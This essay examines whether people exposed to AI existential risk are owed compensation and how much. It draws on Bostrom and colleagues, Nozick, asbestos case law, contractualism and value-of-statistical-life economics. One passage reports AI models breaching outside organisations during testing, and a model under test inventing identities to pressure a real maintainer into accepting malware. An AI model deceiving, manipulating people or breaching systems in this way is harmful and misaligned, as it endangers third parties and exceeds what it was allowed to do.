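# Who is owed compensation for AI risk, and how much each

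## The idea that people exposed to AI risk are owed something

Compensation for AI risk is the proposal that those who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) owe something to the people they endanger, even if no harm occurs. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, illustrate it with a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company on another continent builds a machine far more capable than any human and loses control of it, she may die along with everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that because she shares the risk of the company's project, she should in fairness also share the gains if it goes well.

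Accepting that conclusion leaves most questions about whom to pay, and how much, open. Billions of people are in her position or a similar one. Some are rich, some use the company's products, and some own its shares. Any fund that pays them has a limited amount of money.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities, carries some existential risk, which is a chance of human extinction or of a disaster just as permanent. Bostrom and colleagues largely assume this. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, defends it briefly, arguing that machines can in principle surpass humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, that they may do so fairly soon, and that they may pursue other goals at human expense unless developers align their goals with human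 values. He puts the present risk in double-digit percentages and grants that others can contest the figure.

The argument doesn't require a risk that high, but the risk does have to be more than negligible. Häggström remarks that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and it would be absurd to bill pedestrians for it.

The next step in the argument is that everyone bears this risk, whether or not they agree to it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a risk externality is the part of an activity's risk that falls on people other than those who choose the activity and profit from it. In a February 2026 interview carried by Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

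Häggström compares the head of an AI company with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. But Häggström also recognizes that asking everyone would be difficult. If each person had a veto, no project that affects many people would ever go ahead. Without a veto, individuals could not opt out, so the procedure would not deserve to be called informed consent, according to Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher Häggström cites. Häggström himself favors a democratic decision by a well-informed electorate, though he says no such electorate exists at present. Compensation is a different response to the same difficulty, since people who cannot refuse a risk might at least receive something for bearing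 it.

AI developers have already imposed risks in this way, though far smaller ones than extinction. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September, companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model under test invented identities to pressure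 a real software maintainer, who had not volunteered for the experiment, into accepting malware.

The last step of the argument is that it is unfair for builders to keep the winnings of a gamble while everyone covers the losses, and that sharing the winnings would partly correct this. Bostrom and colleagues address this conclusion only to actors who already give fairness some weight, and they do not defend a complete theory of justice. They use what they call a "vector field" approach, asking in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should move a person's views, wherever those views start. Someone who now cares little about sharing wealth across the world should care somewhat more, and so should someone who already cares a great deal, but the method does not determine how much more.

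Owing people compensation for a risk also doesn't make it permissible to impose that risk. Häggström thinks the risk the leading AI companies impose is unacceptable, and a reader who agrees can still hold that the companies owe compensation for as long as they keep imposing it.

### The Risk Compensation Principle and what it leaves open

Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea beyond AI. Under their Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for the "probabilistic harm" itself when some people put others at risk. The case is strongest when victims can't count on full payment after an injury, because they may be dead or the perpetrator may have neither the funds nor the insurance to pay. Catastrophic AI risk is the extreme example of both problems, since extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

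Risky activities such as experimentation and innovation often benefit outsiders as well as endangering them. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if innovators had to pay for the risks they create for others but could not collect for the benefits, incentives could end up worse than if policymakers ignored both.

For AI, the principle becomes a desideratum (a feature that a good policy should have) called "universal benefit". Under it, everybody alive at the transition to superintelligence, or whom the transition could harm, should get a share of the benefit in compensation for the risk. The wording for the size of that share varies. The girl in Azerbaijan should receive a "commensurate portion" of the benefits. In the next sentence, people at risk should have "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing", and in the final list they get "some share". "Commensurate portion" ties the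 amount at least loosely to the size of the risk, while "some share" would fit any amount above zero.

Very different amounts would count as "some share" of a windfall fund, even a single dollar per person. A windfall fund is money from exceptionally large AI profits that a company or state sets aside for distribution beyond the company's owners. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies finance such distribution by committing in advance to donate part of their profits if those profits reach an extreme level, for example 1% of the world's economic output. In one of its sample calculations, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 owes about $488 billion, which is $61 each if divided equally among today's eight billion people. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person on earth $40,000 a year.

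The phrase also does not specify recipients or intermediaries. It does not imply equal shares, and it leaves open whether the girl's money should go to her, to her village or to the government of Azerbaijan.

### What counts as compensation

Whether $61 is enough depends on what counts as full compensation. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a payment fully compensates a person for someone else's act if the act and the payment together leave her no worse off than she would have been with neither. A smaller payment compensates her only in part.

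The baseline is the situation with neither the act nor the payment, and how much is owed depends greatly on how one describes that situation. Suppose the girl brings her claim against one company. Compared with a world without superintelligence, the company has exposed her to the whole of the risk. The company may answer that a rival would have built the same system a few months later, and that compared with that world it has added almost nothing to her risk. Each of its rivals can say the same, so together they would impose a large risk and none of them would owe anything, which is hard to believe. Setting a baseline for all developers jointly avoids this problem. It also suits the argument of Bostrom and colleagues better, because they ask for compensation for the risk of the whole transition, not for one firm's contribution.

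Even the joint baseline can be read in two ways. One reading compares the girl's position with what it would be if nobody built superintelligence. The other compares it with what it would be if developers built superintelligence slowly and with every reasonable precaution, so she has a claim only for the extra danger that their haste creates. The second reading gives her a smaller claim and assumes that building superintelligence carefully would have wronged nobody.

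Nozick also raises, but sets aside, the question of which baseline to use when a person's position was already getting better or worse. Her present state could be compared with where she was at the time of the act or with where she was heading. The choice matters in practice for AI. Bostrom and colleagues think that superintelligence might bring medicine that greatly extends life, and without it a person who is old or very ill will soon die. A healthy child has more to lose from a catastrophe and less need of the medicine. Two people who face the same risk can therefore be in quite different positions relative to their baselines.

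Who is compensated, and how much, also depends on whether payment comes before or after the event. Suppose a factory gives each of its 100 neighbours a 1 in 100 chance of an injury that costs $10,000, and one neighbour is hurt. Compensation before the event (ex ante) pays every neighbour $100 for bearing the risk. Compensation after the event (ex post) pays only the injured neighbour, who receives $10,000 for the harm. The factory spends the same either way. Under ex ante compensation, however, the injured neighbour is $9,900 short unless she bought insurance with her $100, and the other 99 have been paid although they were not hurt. People disagree about whether those 99 were owed anything.

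The proposal for the girl in Azerbaijan is an awkward mixture of the two. What entitles her to payment is the risk, as in compensation before the event, but the money reaches her only if things turn out well, because only then are there gains to share. One can still apply Nozick's test by comparing her prospects with the baseline instead of comparing outcomes. Write V for how good her life would be if nobody built superintelligence, p for the chance of a catastrophe that kills her, and G for how good her life will be if all goes well, payment included. Count the catastrophe as zero. If she cares only about the average of the possible outcomes, the promise fully compensates her when

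(1 − p) × G ≥ V, which is the same as G ≥ V / (1 − p).

If the risk is 1%, her life in the good outcome must be about 1% better than it would have been without superintelligence. At 10% it must be about 11% better, and at 50% twice as good. Money may be able to improve a poor villager's life that much, but it is much less clear that it could do so for someone who already has most of what money can buy.

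### Compensation and other reasons for sharing

Many proposals to spread the gains from AI have nothing to do with AI risk. Bostrom and colleagues give two arguments for sharing that don't depend on it. The first is that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence first, and most people would prefer a certain modest share to a small chance of a vast fortune, so an insurance-like scheme agreed in advance would suit nearly everyone. The second is that in an extremely rich world a tiny fraction of output could secure a good life for all, and it would be a great pity if those in control gave nothing. They call the minimal generosity that would prevent this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

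O'Keefe and colleagues stress lost jobs, extreme inequality and the turbulence of the transition. They discuss compensation only for workers who lose their livelihoods to AI through no fault of their own. In their illustrative formula, what a company owes depends on its profits relative to world output, not on the danger it created, so a company that risked everyone's life but made only modest profits would owe nothing.

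We can distinguish these grounds by imagining that superintelligence had been proved perfectly safe. People would still lose jobs, the winners would still be enormously rich, and the case for insurance would still hold, but the girl would no longer have a claim to compensation for risk.

Who gets paid also depends on whether a fund is based on need or on exposure to risk. If only one of two equally poor villagers is within reach of a possible catastrophe, a fund based on need treats them alike, while a fund that compensates for risk pays only the one in danger. The risk fund would also pay an exposed billionaire who had no part in AI development, which a fund for the poor would not. When the risk is extinction, this difference nearly disappears because everyone is in danger, but the two approaches still differ on how much to pay. Epsilon-magnanimity mainly requires that the rich give more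 than zero, and Bostrom and colleagues allow that, in a really extreme case, it might not matter much whether a super-rich state gives 0.1% or 10%. If the money is owed as compensation, it matters a great deal whether people receive a hundredth of the debt or all of it.

### Questions for a rule of division

A limited fund that is meant to compensate people for AI risk needs a rule for dividing it. The rule has to answer at least these questions:

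- Does a person have a claim if she was exposed to the risk and nothing happened to her? If she does, what is her exposure worth?
- Should everyone receive the same amount, or should people who face a greater danger, or who have fewer means of protection and recovery, receive more?
- Does having no say in the decision strengthen a claim, and do users, employees and investors who took the risk willingly have a weaker one?
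- Should the fund deduct the benefits that AI has already brought to the claimant?
- May a government that taxes AI companies put its own citizens ahead of foreigners who face the same risk?
- Who holds the claim: the individual, her community or her state?
- Can people who are not yet born have claims, and who would collect for them?
- If the money runs short, do people whom AI has already harmed come before those it has merely put at risk?

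## Whether exposure without injury gives anyone a claim

Suppose superintelligence arrives, no catastrophe follows, and the girl in Azerbaijan lives to ninety. For some years, companies on another continent risked her life without her noticing. Whether they owe her anything for those years depends on whether being exposed to the risk harmed or wronged her.

### How courts treat exposure without injury

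Courts have faced a similar question over asbestos, which can cause disease decades after a person inhales it. In Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating (2007), workers sued employers who had negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. The workers had pleural plaques, patches of scarring on the membrane around the lungs. These caused no symptoms, but the workers knew that they might develop something worse. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that the scarring, the risk and the anxiety did not amount to damage, either separately or together. In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997), the US Supreme Court ruled against a railway worker who had breathed asbestos dust on the job and feared cancer. Under the federal statute on railway injuries, he could not be compensated for his distress unless he developed symptoms of a disease, and he could not claim a lump sum for medical check-ups.

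*Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) observes that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law (the law of compensation for private wrongs), then challenges that rule. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) defends the rule, arguing that negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure people but no separate duty to avoid creating risks.

Waiting for an injury makes some sense for asbestos, because a worker who falls ill can sue then if the employer or an insurer still exists. If the harm were extinction, the girl could never sue afterward. The asbestos cases also settle only who can sue whom, which leaves open the moral question of whether exposed people are owed compensation. A legislature could pay them from a windfall fund without changing the law of negligence.

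### Whether a risk is itself a harm

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not the Perry who co-wrote *Negligence Without Harm*) argues that someone who escapes injury has lost nothing. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains Perry's argument with the example of a toxin that gives a serious lung disease to 25% of the workers who breathe it. In a simple version of the case, whether a worker falls ill depends entirely on whether he has certain bodily traits, so workers without those traits were never going to fall ill. The 25% figure describes the group, and we apply it to an individual only because we don't know whether he has the traits. If we knew, we would talk about who gets hurt instead of about risk.

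Claire Finkelstein, another legal philosopher, holds that risk is a harm in its own right. In a case similar to one she uses, an airline lets a plane take off with a technical defect, and the passengers land safely. Finkelstein would say that the airline still harmed them, because each of them would have preferred to be in a sound plane, with a lower chance of dying. She calls this a "risk-harm" and distinguishes it from the "outcome-harm" of a crash.

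Her account fits the anger passengers would feel on learning about the defect. It is harder to apply to the girl, who has no preferences about AI. She surely prefers to stay alive, but in this story she does, so nobody has frustrated that preference. We could say she also prefers to face no risk at all, but then every passing car would harm her too.

Perry later accepted that some exposures change the person. A toxin can alter the body in ways that cause no illness now but make one more likely later, and it is natural to call that a harm even if the illness never comes. AI development does not change the girl's body in this way. Her situation is more like the passengers', because she faces the same outcome as everyone else.

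The dispute is still open, though most writers side with Perry. Bowen (2022) argues in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* that risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases, so harmfulness cannot explain why risk matters morally. Zhou (2024) argues in *Undesirably risky affairs* that unwanted risks can harm the people exposed to them, but concedes that this view is widely unpopular.

Fear is a more ordinary kind of harm, and some people fear AI. But a fund that paid for fear would compensate anxious readers of technology news and leave out the girl, who has never heard of the danger. It would also have to decide whose fears were reasonable. A review on the legal website Jotwell, discussing the work of the philosopher John Oberdiek, makes the point that if imposing a risk is wrong, it is wrong whether or not anybody gets hurt or upset.

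### Whether a risk can wrong someone without harming her

Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but thinks they can still violate a person's rights by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, a person who crosses it has fewer safe paths, even if she doesn't know about the traps and misses them all. In another of his examples, every red car of a certain model will explode and every blue one is safe. A buyer has lost the option of safely choosing red, whichever colour she buys.

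Steigleder objects that losing options often matters very little. Roadworks also close off parts of a pavement, and nobody has a complaint if there are barriers and a safe way round. Hidden traps are worse because people may fall into them, so Oberdiek's argument seems to depend on the danger of injury. This problem is more serious for extinction risk, because the girl cannot avoid a global catastrophe by taking another path. If the catastrophe is coming, all her options end in it, and if it isn't, they are all as safe as before. So saying that the developers may have taken away her options only restates that they may kill her.

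Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, adds the case of someone who shoots at a person in a coma and misses. The person in the coma had no choices to lose, yet the shooter clearly wronged her. Placani argues that the wrong lies in a lack of respect. Trying to injure someone treats her as a target, which sets back her interest in dignity even if the attempt fails, and Placani counts that setback as a harm.

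Placani's argument covers people who impose a risk without consent and intend harm. AI companies don't aim to kill anyone, so it does not apply to them directly. She allows that reckless or negligent risks may also offend dignity but leaves open which ones do. A critic of AI developers would have to argue that going ahead with a project that might kill billions of people, without asking any of them, shows a similar disregard.

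Steigleder's own argument is simpler and relies on neither options nor dignity. Smith points a pistol at Jones and pulls the trigger without knowing whether the gun is loaded. The magazine is empty, so Jones was never in danger. Smith still should not have done it, because what he was allowed to do depended on what he could reasonably know at the time. Steigleder argues that if people have a right that others not kill them, they also have a right that others not put their lives at risk without sufficient reason.

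On this view, the girl can have a complaint even if Perry is right about harm. A company that releases a superintelligent system without good evidence that it is safe is in Smith's position, even if the system turns out to be harmless. But whether she has a complaint depends on the company's reasons, because Steigleder also gives agents a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. Someone who thinks the expected benefits of superintelligence justify the danger would conclude that nobody has violated the girl's rights, and would need another argument for paying her.

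### The paralysis problem and paying for permission

A right against risk needs some limit like Steigleder's. Driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, and many other everyday activities also endanger someone, so a right against all risk would forbid ordinary life. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Consent doesn't solve it, because a driver can't know in advance whom he might hit.

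As Hayenhjelm summarises it in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Nozick's solution in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) permits a person to do something risky without consent if he commits himself beforehand to compensate in full anyone he injures. Nozick did not think that compensation could make every act permissible. If people could assault one another whenever they paid afterwards, everyone would live in fear, including those who were never attacked. He also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. For example, a community that forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, for the safety of others, should compensate him for the disadvantage this causes.

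Under Nozick's rule, the girl receives nothing as long as she is unhurt. But the rule lets people impose a risk only if they can honestly promise full compensation afterwards, and nobody can make that promise about human extinction. An AI developer that relied on Nozick would therefore still need her consent.

The philosopher Peter Railton objected to buying permission in this way. He argued that if anyone may endanger me as long as they pay, compensation becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Someone who imposes a risk on me without asking what I want has made a decision that belonged to me, and paying me does not change that.

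Hayenhjelm makes this objection more precise by asking what it means for a victim to be indifferent between being left alone and being harmed and then paid. On one reading, it means the payment leaves her "no worse off". This reading ignores any wrong that isn't a loss of well-being, and it implies that poor people can be wronged for very little compensation. If a victim lacks food and schooling, anyone who provides them can harm her badly and still leave her better off overall. The same worry applies to the test in the previous section, which compared the girl's prospects with and without superintelligence. Because she is poor, a modest sum might meet the test, and a company could then say it had fully compensated her for risking her life.

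The other reading is that she "would not mind", as when someone borrows a partner's umbrella knowing that the partner would say yes. But a preference is not consent, as Hayenhjelm shows by imagining a voter who has read about only one of two candidates and for the moment prefers that one. Nobody may cast her vote for her on that basis, because it is up to her to decide when she knows enough. A company that estimated what payment the average person would accept for the risk of extinction, and relied on that estimate to go ahead, would be deciding for eight billion people in the same way.

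Hayenhjelm concludes that compensation cannot justify imposing a risk beforehand, but she thinks it has other uses. Exposing people to an excessive risk wrongs all of them, and injuring some of them is a separate wrong. Compensation can repair the first wrong afterwards if the payment expresses real regret and an intention not to repeat the act. People who were exposed but not injured therefore have a claim of their own, whether or not risk itself counts as a harm. An AI company could not repair the wrong by paying people every year while continuing to endanger them, because those payments would not express an intention to stop.

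Payment can also spread the burdens of a risk that everyone has agreed to run. People who live next to a nuclear power plant might receive money because they bear more of the danger than others who also want the electricity. AI development doesn't yet fit this case because there is no such agreement.

### Whether AI risk is large enough

*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two ways in which a defender of rights against risk might avoid paralysis. She can say that a risk violates rights only above some threshold, or she can let people impose risks but hold that every infringement, however small, creates a duty to compensate. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the paralysis problem is probably fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

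Compensating everyone for every risk imposed on them would be impractical. A driver would owe a tiny amount to every pedestrian he passed, most of whom he could never identify, and they would owe him something when they drove. Working out the payments would cost far more than the payments were worth. Compensating only for risks above a threshold would require explaining why a risk of 1 in 10,000 violates someone's rights if a risk of 1 in 11,000 does not.

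The exact threshold may not matter much for AI. In 2022, superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, far below Häggström's estimate. That is still 3,800 times one in a million, which philosophers often use as an example of a risk that people may impose on one another. A threshold high enough to allow a 0.38% chance of killing everyone would also allow many other risks that almost nobody accepts. The serious dispute is over the estimates, since someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can accept the right and deny that AI developers violate it.

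A threshold should apply to the project as a whole or, as with the joint baseline, to the industry as a whole, rather than to each step. Otherwise, a company could divide a dangerous project into thousands of steps, each below the limit, and the girl would have no complaint against any of them.

Steigleder offers a non-numerical test, which distinguishes risks that people could not generally forbid without unduly restricting everyone's freedom from risks that they could not generally permit without unduly endangering everyone's well-being. Ordinary driving is presumably the first kind of risk, and building superintelligence seems to be the second. A ban on building it would restrict a few companies and leave everyone else free to do almost everything they do now, although they would lose any benefits the technology might have brought.

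### Apocalypse insurance

If the risk is large enough to create a claim and nobody can pay afterwards, the obvious alternative is to pay now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2023), argues for this in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*. He proposes that AI companies should have to buy insurance priced according to their behaviour, so that they can't afford to be reckless. An ordinary insurer would charge almost nothing to insure against the end of the world, because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore wants the premiums to go directly to every citizen whose life the company puts at risk, before anything happens. He presents this as the correct answer in principle but doesn't expect any country to adopt it. In practice he favours a global shutdown of AI development, enforced by states.

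Soares describes the payment as a trade in which people accept a risk for money. In a trade, either side can refuse. Someone with fifty million dollars might refuse a one-in-six chance of death no matter how much she was offered, and since a company cannot endanger everybody except her, her refusal would stop the project. If an agency sets the price and overrules her, the trade becomes a forced sale and Railton's objection applies.

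Soares would also let a company pay part of the premium out of the value its technology might later create. This makes the premium easier to afford but weakens the scheme. A company that plans to keep 10% of an enormous future fortune can promise to keep only 9%, covering its premium without spending anything today or making its system any safer.

Some libertarians reject the argument at an earlier step. They hold that force is justified only against aggression, and that creating a diffuse risk is not aggression. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Murray Rothbard required a threat to be palpable, immediate and direct before force could be used against it, because he feared that governments would use vague future dangers to excuse any amount of tyranny. Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, accepts the risk that planes pose to the houses beneath them. On this view, an AI company that might lose control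 of its system has not attacked anyone and owes nothing.

Rothbard's worry is reasonable when the danger is speculative and small, since people can claim that almost any activity endangers somebody. But his rule doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so it treats a 10% chance of killing everyone the same as a one-in-ten-billion chance if both are diffuse and unintended. Few people who believed the 10% figure would think the company was merely exercising its freedom.

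### The Amish farmer

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) also uses planes over houses as its main example, and is about whether payment should come before or after an injury. Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so small complaints from millions of people don't add up to a large one. Roughly, we should adopt the principle under which the worst individual complaint is least serious.

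Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies. He is one of ten million people who live under a flight path, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by falling debris in their lifetime. About ten will be hit, including Jeb, who loses an arm.

Under ex ante contractualism, whether a principle is justified depends on what people stand to gain or lose before anyone knows who the victims will be. Air travel is permitted because Jeb faces only a tiny risk, and travellers have more to lose from a ban on flying than he has from its continuing. Under ex post contractualism, justification depends on how people can be expected to end up. Someone will almost certainly be severely injured, which is a worse burden than doing without flights, so that person can reject air travel even though nobody can yet name him.

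Compensation can change the second verdict. If $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm, guaranteeing each victim that sum removes their objection, and flying may continue. The guarantee costs $5 million for ten victims. Dividing the same $5 million among all ten million people in advance would give each person $0.50.

Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the first arrangement is better. A person who cares only about average outcomes values a guaranteed $0.50 and a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 equally, and prefers the advance payment if it rises to $1. The theory would then let the airlines pay Jeb a dollar in advance and later tell him, as he lies in his field, that they owe him nothing more. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

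One reply is that everyone has a duty to help an injured person anyway. Endörfer answers that if the duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb remains far worse off than he needs to be. If it is generous enough to replace the $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too. The ex ante version then loses its main advantage, because critics accuse the ex post version of forbidding too much. Another reply is that most people dislike risk and would refuse the $0.50. Endörfer answers that they would accept some larger sum, such as $10,000. Paying everyone that much would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million, but contractualism does not add up small burdens, so the higher total is no objection if enough people share the bill.

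Paying both sums doesn't solve the ex ante theory's problem either. A plan that gives everyone $0.50 and each victim another $500,000 is worth $1 per person on average, so under the theory it is equivalent to paying everyone $1 and the injured nothing more.

The objection is convincing for Jeb, and it counts against spending a windfall fund entirely on equal payments to everyone exposed. But it holds only if Jeb survives to collect.

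### When the harm would kill everyone who could be paid

If the debris would kill Jeb and everybody who might inherit from him, a promise of $500,000 after the event is worth nothing to him, while $0.50 today keeps its value. The two arrangements are no longer equal in advance, so ex ante contractualism gives a clear reason to pay now. The callousness objection also no longer applies, because no maimed survivor would be left for a later payment to help.

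Under ex post contractualism, no payment can compensate for death. Endörfer says that a practice that will foreseeably kill people is therefore wrong unless banning it would lead to even more deaths, as making ambulances obey ordinary traffic rules might. He accepts that this is demanding, and suggests that perhaps flight paths should not cross residential areas. A defender of AI could use the ambulance argument by claiming that superintelligent medicine would save more people than AI is expected to kill. If eight billion people faced a 10% risk of death, it would have to save more than 800 million.

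But it isn't clear that ex post contractualism forbids the gamble. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a chance of about 1 in *n* of suffering it, or, as he also puts it, if the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to one. Both descriptions fit the case of Jeb and his neighbours, because ten million separate chances of one in a million make it more than 99.99% certain that someone will be hit. Extinction risk is different because either everyone dies or nobody does. If the risk is 1%, each person's chance of death is far above 1 in eight billion and the expected number of deaths is 80 million, but the chance that anyone dies is only 1%.

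If we use the second description, extinction at 1% is not foreseeable, and Endörfer allows ex post contractualists to discount unforeseeable harms by their improbability. The theory would then forbid an airline to kill about ten strangers but might permit a company to take a 1% chance of killing everyone. The number of people in danger doesn't strengthen the case against the company, because each person may complain only for herself. That is a good reason to use the first description for catastrophes, or to doubt that contractualism can deal with them without counting lives in some way.

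A share of the gains from AI reaches the girl only if all goes well. It satisfies ex ante contractualism better than the ex post version because it improves her prospects in advance. Under the ex post version, she has a complaint that the money could answer only if a catastrophe happens, and in that case she gets nothing.

But not every AI catastrophe would kill everyone. One that killed a tenth of the population would leave billions of survivors, many of them injured or bereaved, and some institutions that could still pay. Those survivors would be in Jeb's position. A fund that had already spent everything on equal advance payments would have nothing left for them.

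## What one person's exposure is worth

Suppose the girl in Azerbaijan has a claim because AI developers exposed her to a 1% chance of death. Whoever runs the fund then has to decide how much money that chance is worth. Governments already do something similar when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Removing that risk would save one of them on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure how much any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

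Economists mostly estimate the value of a statistical life from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the workers who take it are accepting risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death. Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, put American estimates at around $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

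Wages reveal this rate only if workers know the dangers and have other jobs to choose from. Dorman and Boden (2023), in *Risk without reward*, call it a myth that higher wages compensate workers for hazardous jobs. If they are right, estimates based on wages don't reliably show how much money people would accept to take a risk. The estimates also come from small risks, and Kniesner and Viscusi call the value a "local tradeoff rate". It may not apply to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger than the one in the example.

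### The sum of all claims

The Stanford economist Charles Jones nevertheless applies the figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's output. For 8.2 billion people, the claims total $820 trillion, or about seven years of world output at roughly $120 trillion a year. At the department's $14.2 million a life, they total almost ten years of output.

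The total is sensitive to the inputs. At the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38%, it falls to about $310 trillion. At a 1% risk, it falls to about $140 trillion if we make the value of life proportional to income in every country instead of applying an American figure to everybody. That is still more than the world produces in a year.

No existing or proposed fund comes close to these amounts. The sample windfall payment of $61 each would cover about six cents of every $100 owed, so a fund would need a rule for dividing too little money. The debt might become payable if superintelligence produces the enormous economy that some people expect. An income of $40,000 a year for everyone would cover $100,000 in two and a half years for those who lived to receive it.

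### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to accept it

The $100,000 is what a person would pay to avoid the risk. She might demand a different amount to accept it, because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. For small risks the two amounts should be close, and the wages of Americans who change jobs show no significant gap between them. However, other research often finds that people demand much more than they would pay.

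How we should measure an imposed risk depends on who had the right to decide. We could ask what the girl would pay to avoid the risk, but that treats danger as her starting point and safety as something she must buy from the developers. If we ask what she would accept to bear it, we start from her safety, and the developers must buy permission to endanger her. Anyone who thinks she has a right against the risk should use the second measure, which also fits Nozick's test of full compensation.

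### Risks that no payment compensates

In the first section's formula, (1 − p) × G ≥ V, her life if she survives (G) must be better than her life without the risk (V) by enough to offset the chance of death (p). Whether money can improve her life that much depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her.

Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a number for how good a life is at each level of consumption. Take the function

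u(C) = a − 1/C,

where C is everything she will consume over her lifetime and death counts as zero. Each extra dollar adds less than the last, and no amount of money can raise u above a.

To find a, we can use the value she puts on her life. An extra dollar adds 1/C² to her utility. Dividing the utility of her whole life by this gives the value of her life in dollars, which is (a − 1/C) × C², or aC² − C. Let v be that value divided by C. Then

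v = aC − 1, so a = (1 + v)/C and u(C) = v/C.

The best life that money could buy is therefore only (1 + v)/v times as good as the one she has. A payment can make up for the risk only if (1 − p) × a is greater than u(C), which means

(1 − p)(1 + v) > v, or p < 1/(1 + v).

An American who expects to consume $2 million over the rest of her life and values that life at $10 million would have a v of 5, which puts the limit at one in six, or about 17%. Below the limit, the payment she needs is C × vp / (1 − (1 + v)p), which rises much faster than the risk.

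| Risk of death | Most she would pay to avoid it | Risk × $10 million | Least she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95,000 | $100,000 | $106,000 |
| 5% | $400,000 | $500,000 | $714,000 |
| 10% | $667,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| 15% | $857,000 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 17% | $919,000 | $1.7 million | No sum is enough |

At 1% it hardly matters which measure we use. At the double-digit risks that Häggström believes in, it matters a great deal.

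The limit depends on the utility function. Economists often use a family of functions in which a number γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. The function above has γ = 2, and for any γ above 1 the limit is 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v). If γ is 3 and v is still 5, the limit drops to about 9%. If γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling, so some payment can make up for any risk short of certain death, though the amounts soon become absurd. With v at 5, she would need to consume almost 150 times as much as before to make up for a 50% risk, and a twenty-digit multiple for a 90% risk.

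The calculation also assumes that money is worth nothing to her once she is dead. Someone with children might accept a higher risk if the children would inherit the payment, but extinction would leave no heirs.

We can't apply the same curve to the girl. A person with half the American's consumption has a v of 2 and a limit of one in three, which is plausible, since money can improve her life more. But for anyone with less than a sixth of the American's consumption, the formula implies that life is worse than death. Billions of people consume less than that, and they don't see their lives that way. We would need a different curve for them, and it might give a quite different limit.

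### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses the same family of functions to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed chance of extinction each year it runs. Society should stop running the AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones starts this value at 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American who consumes about $40,000 a year.

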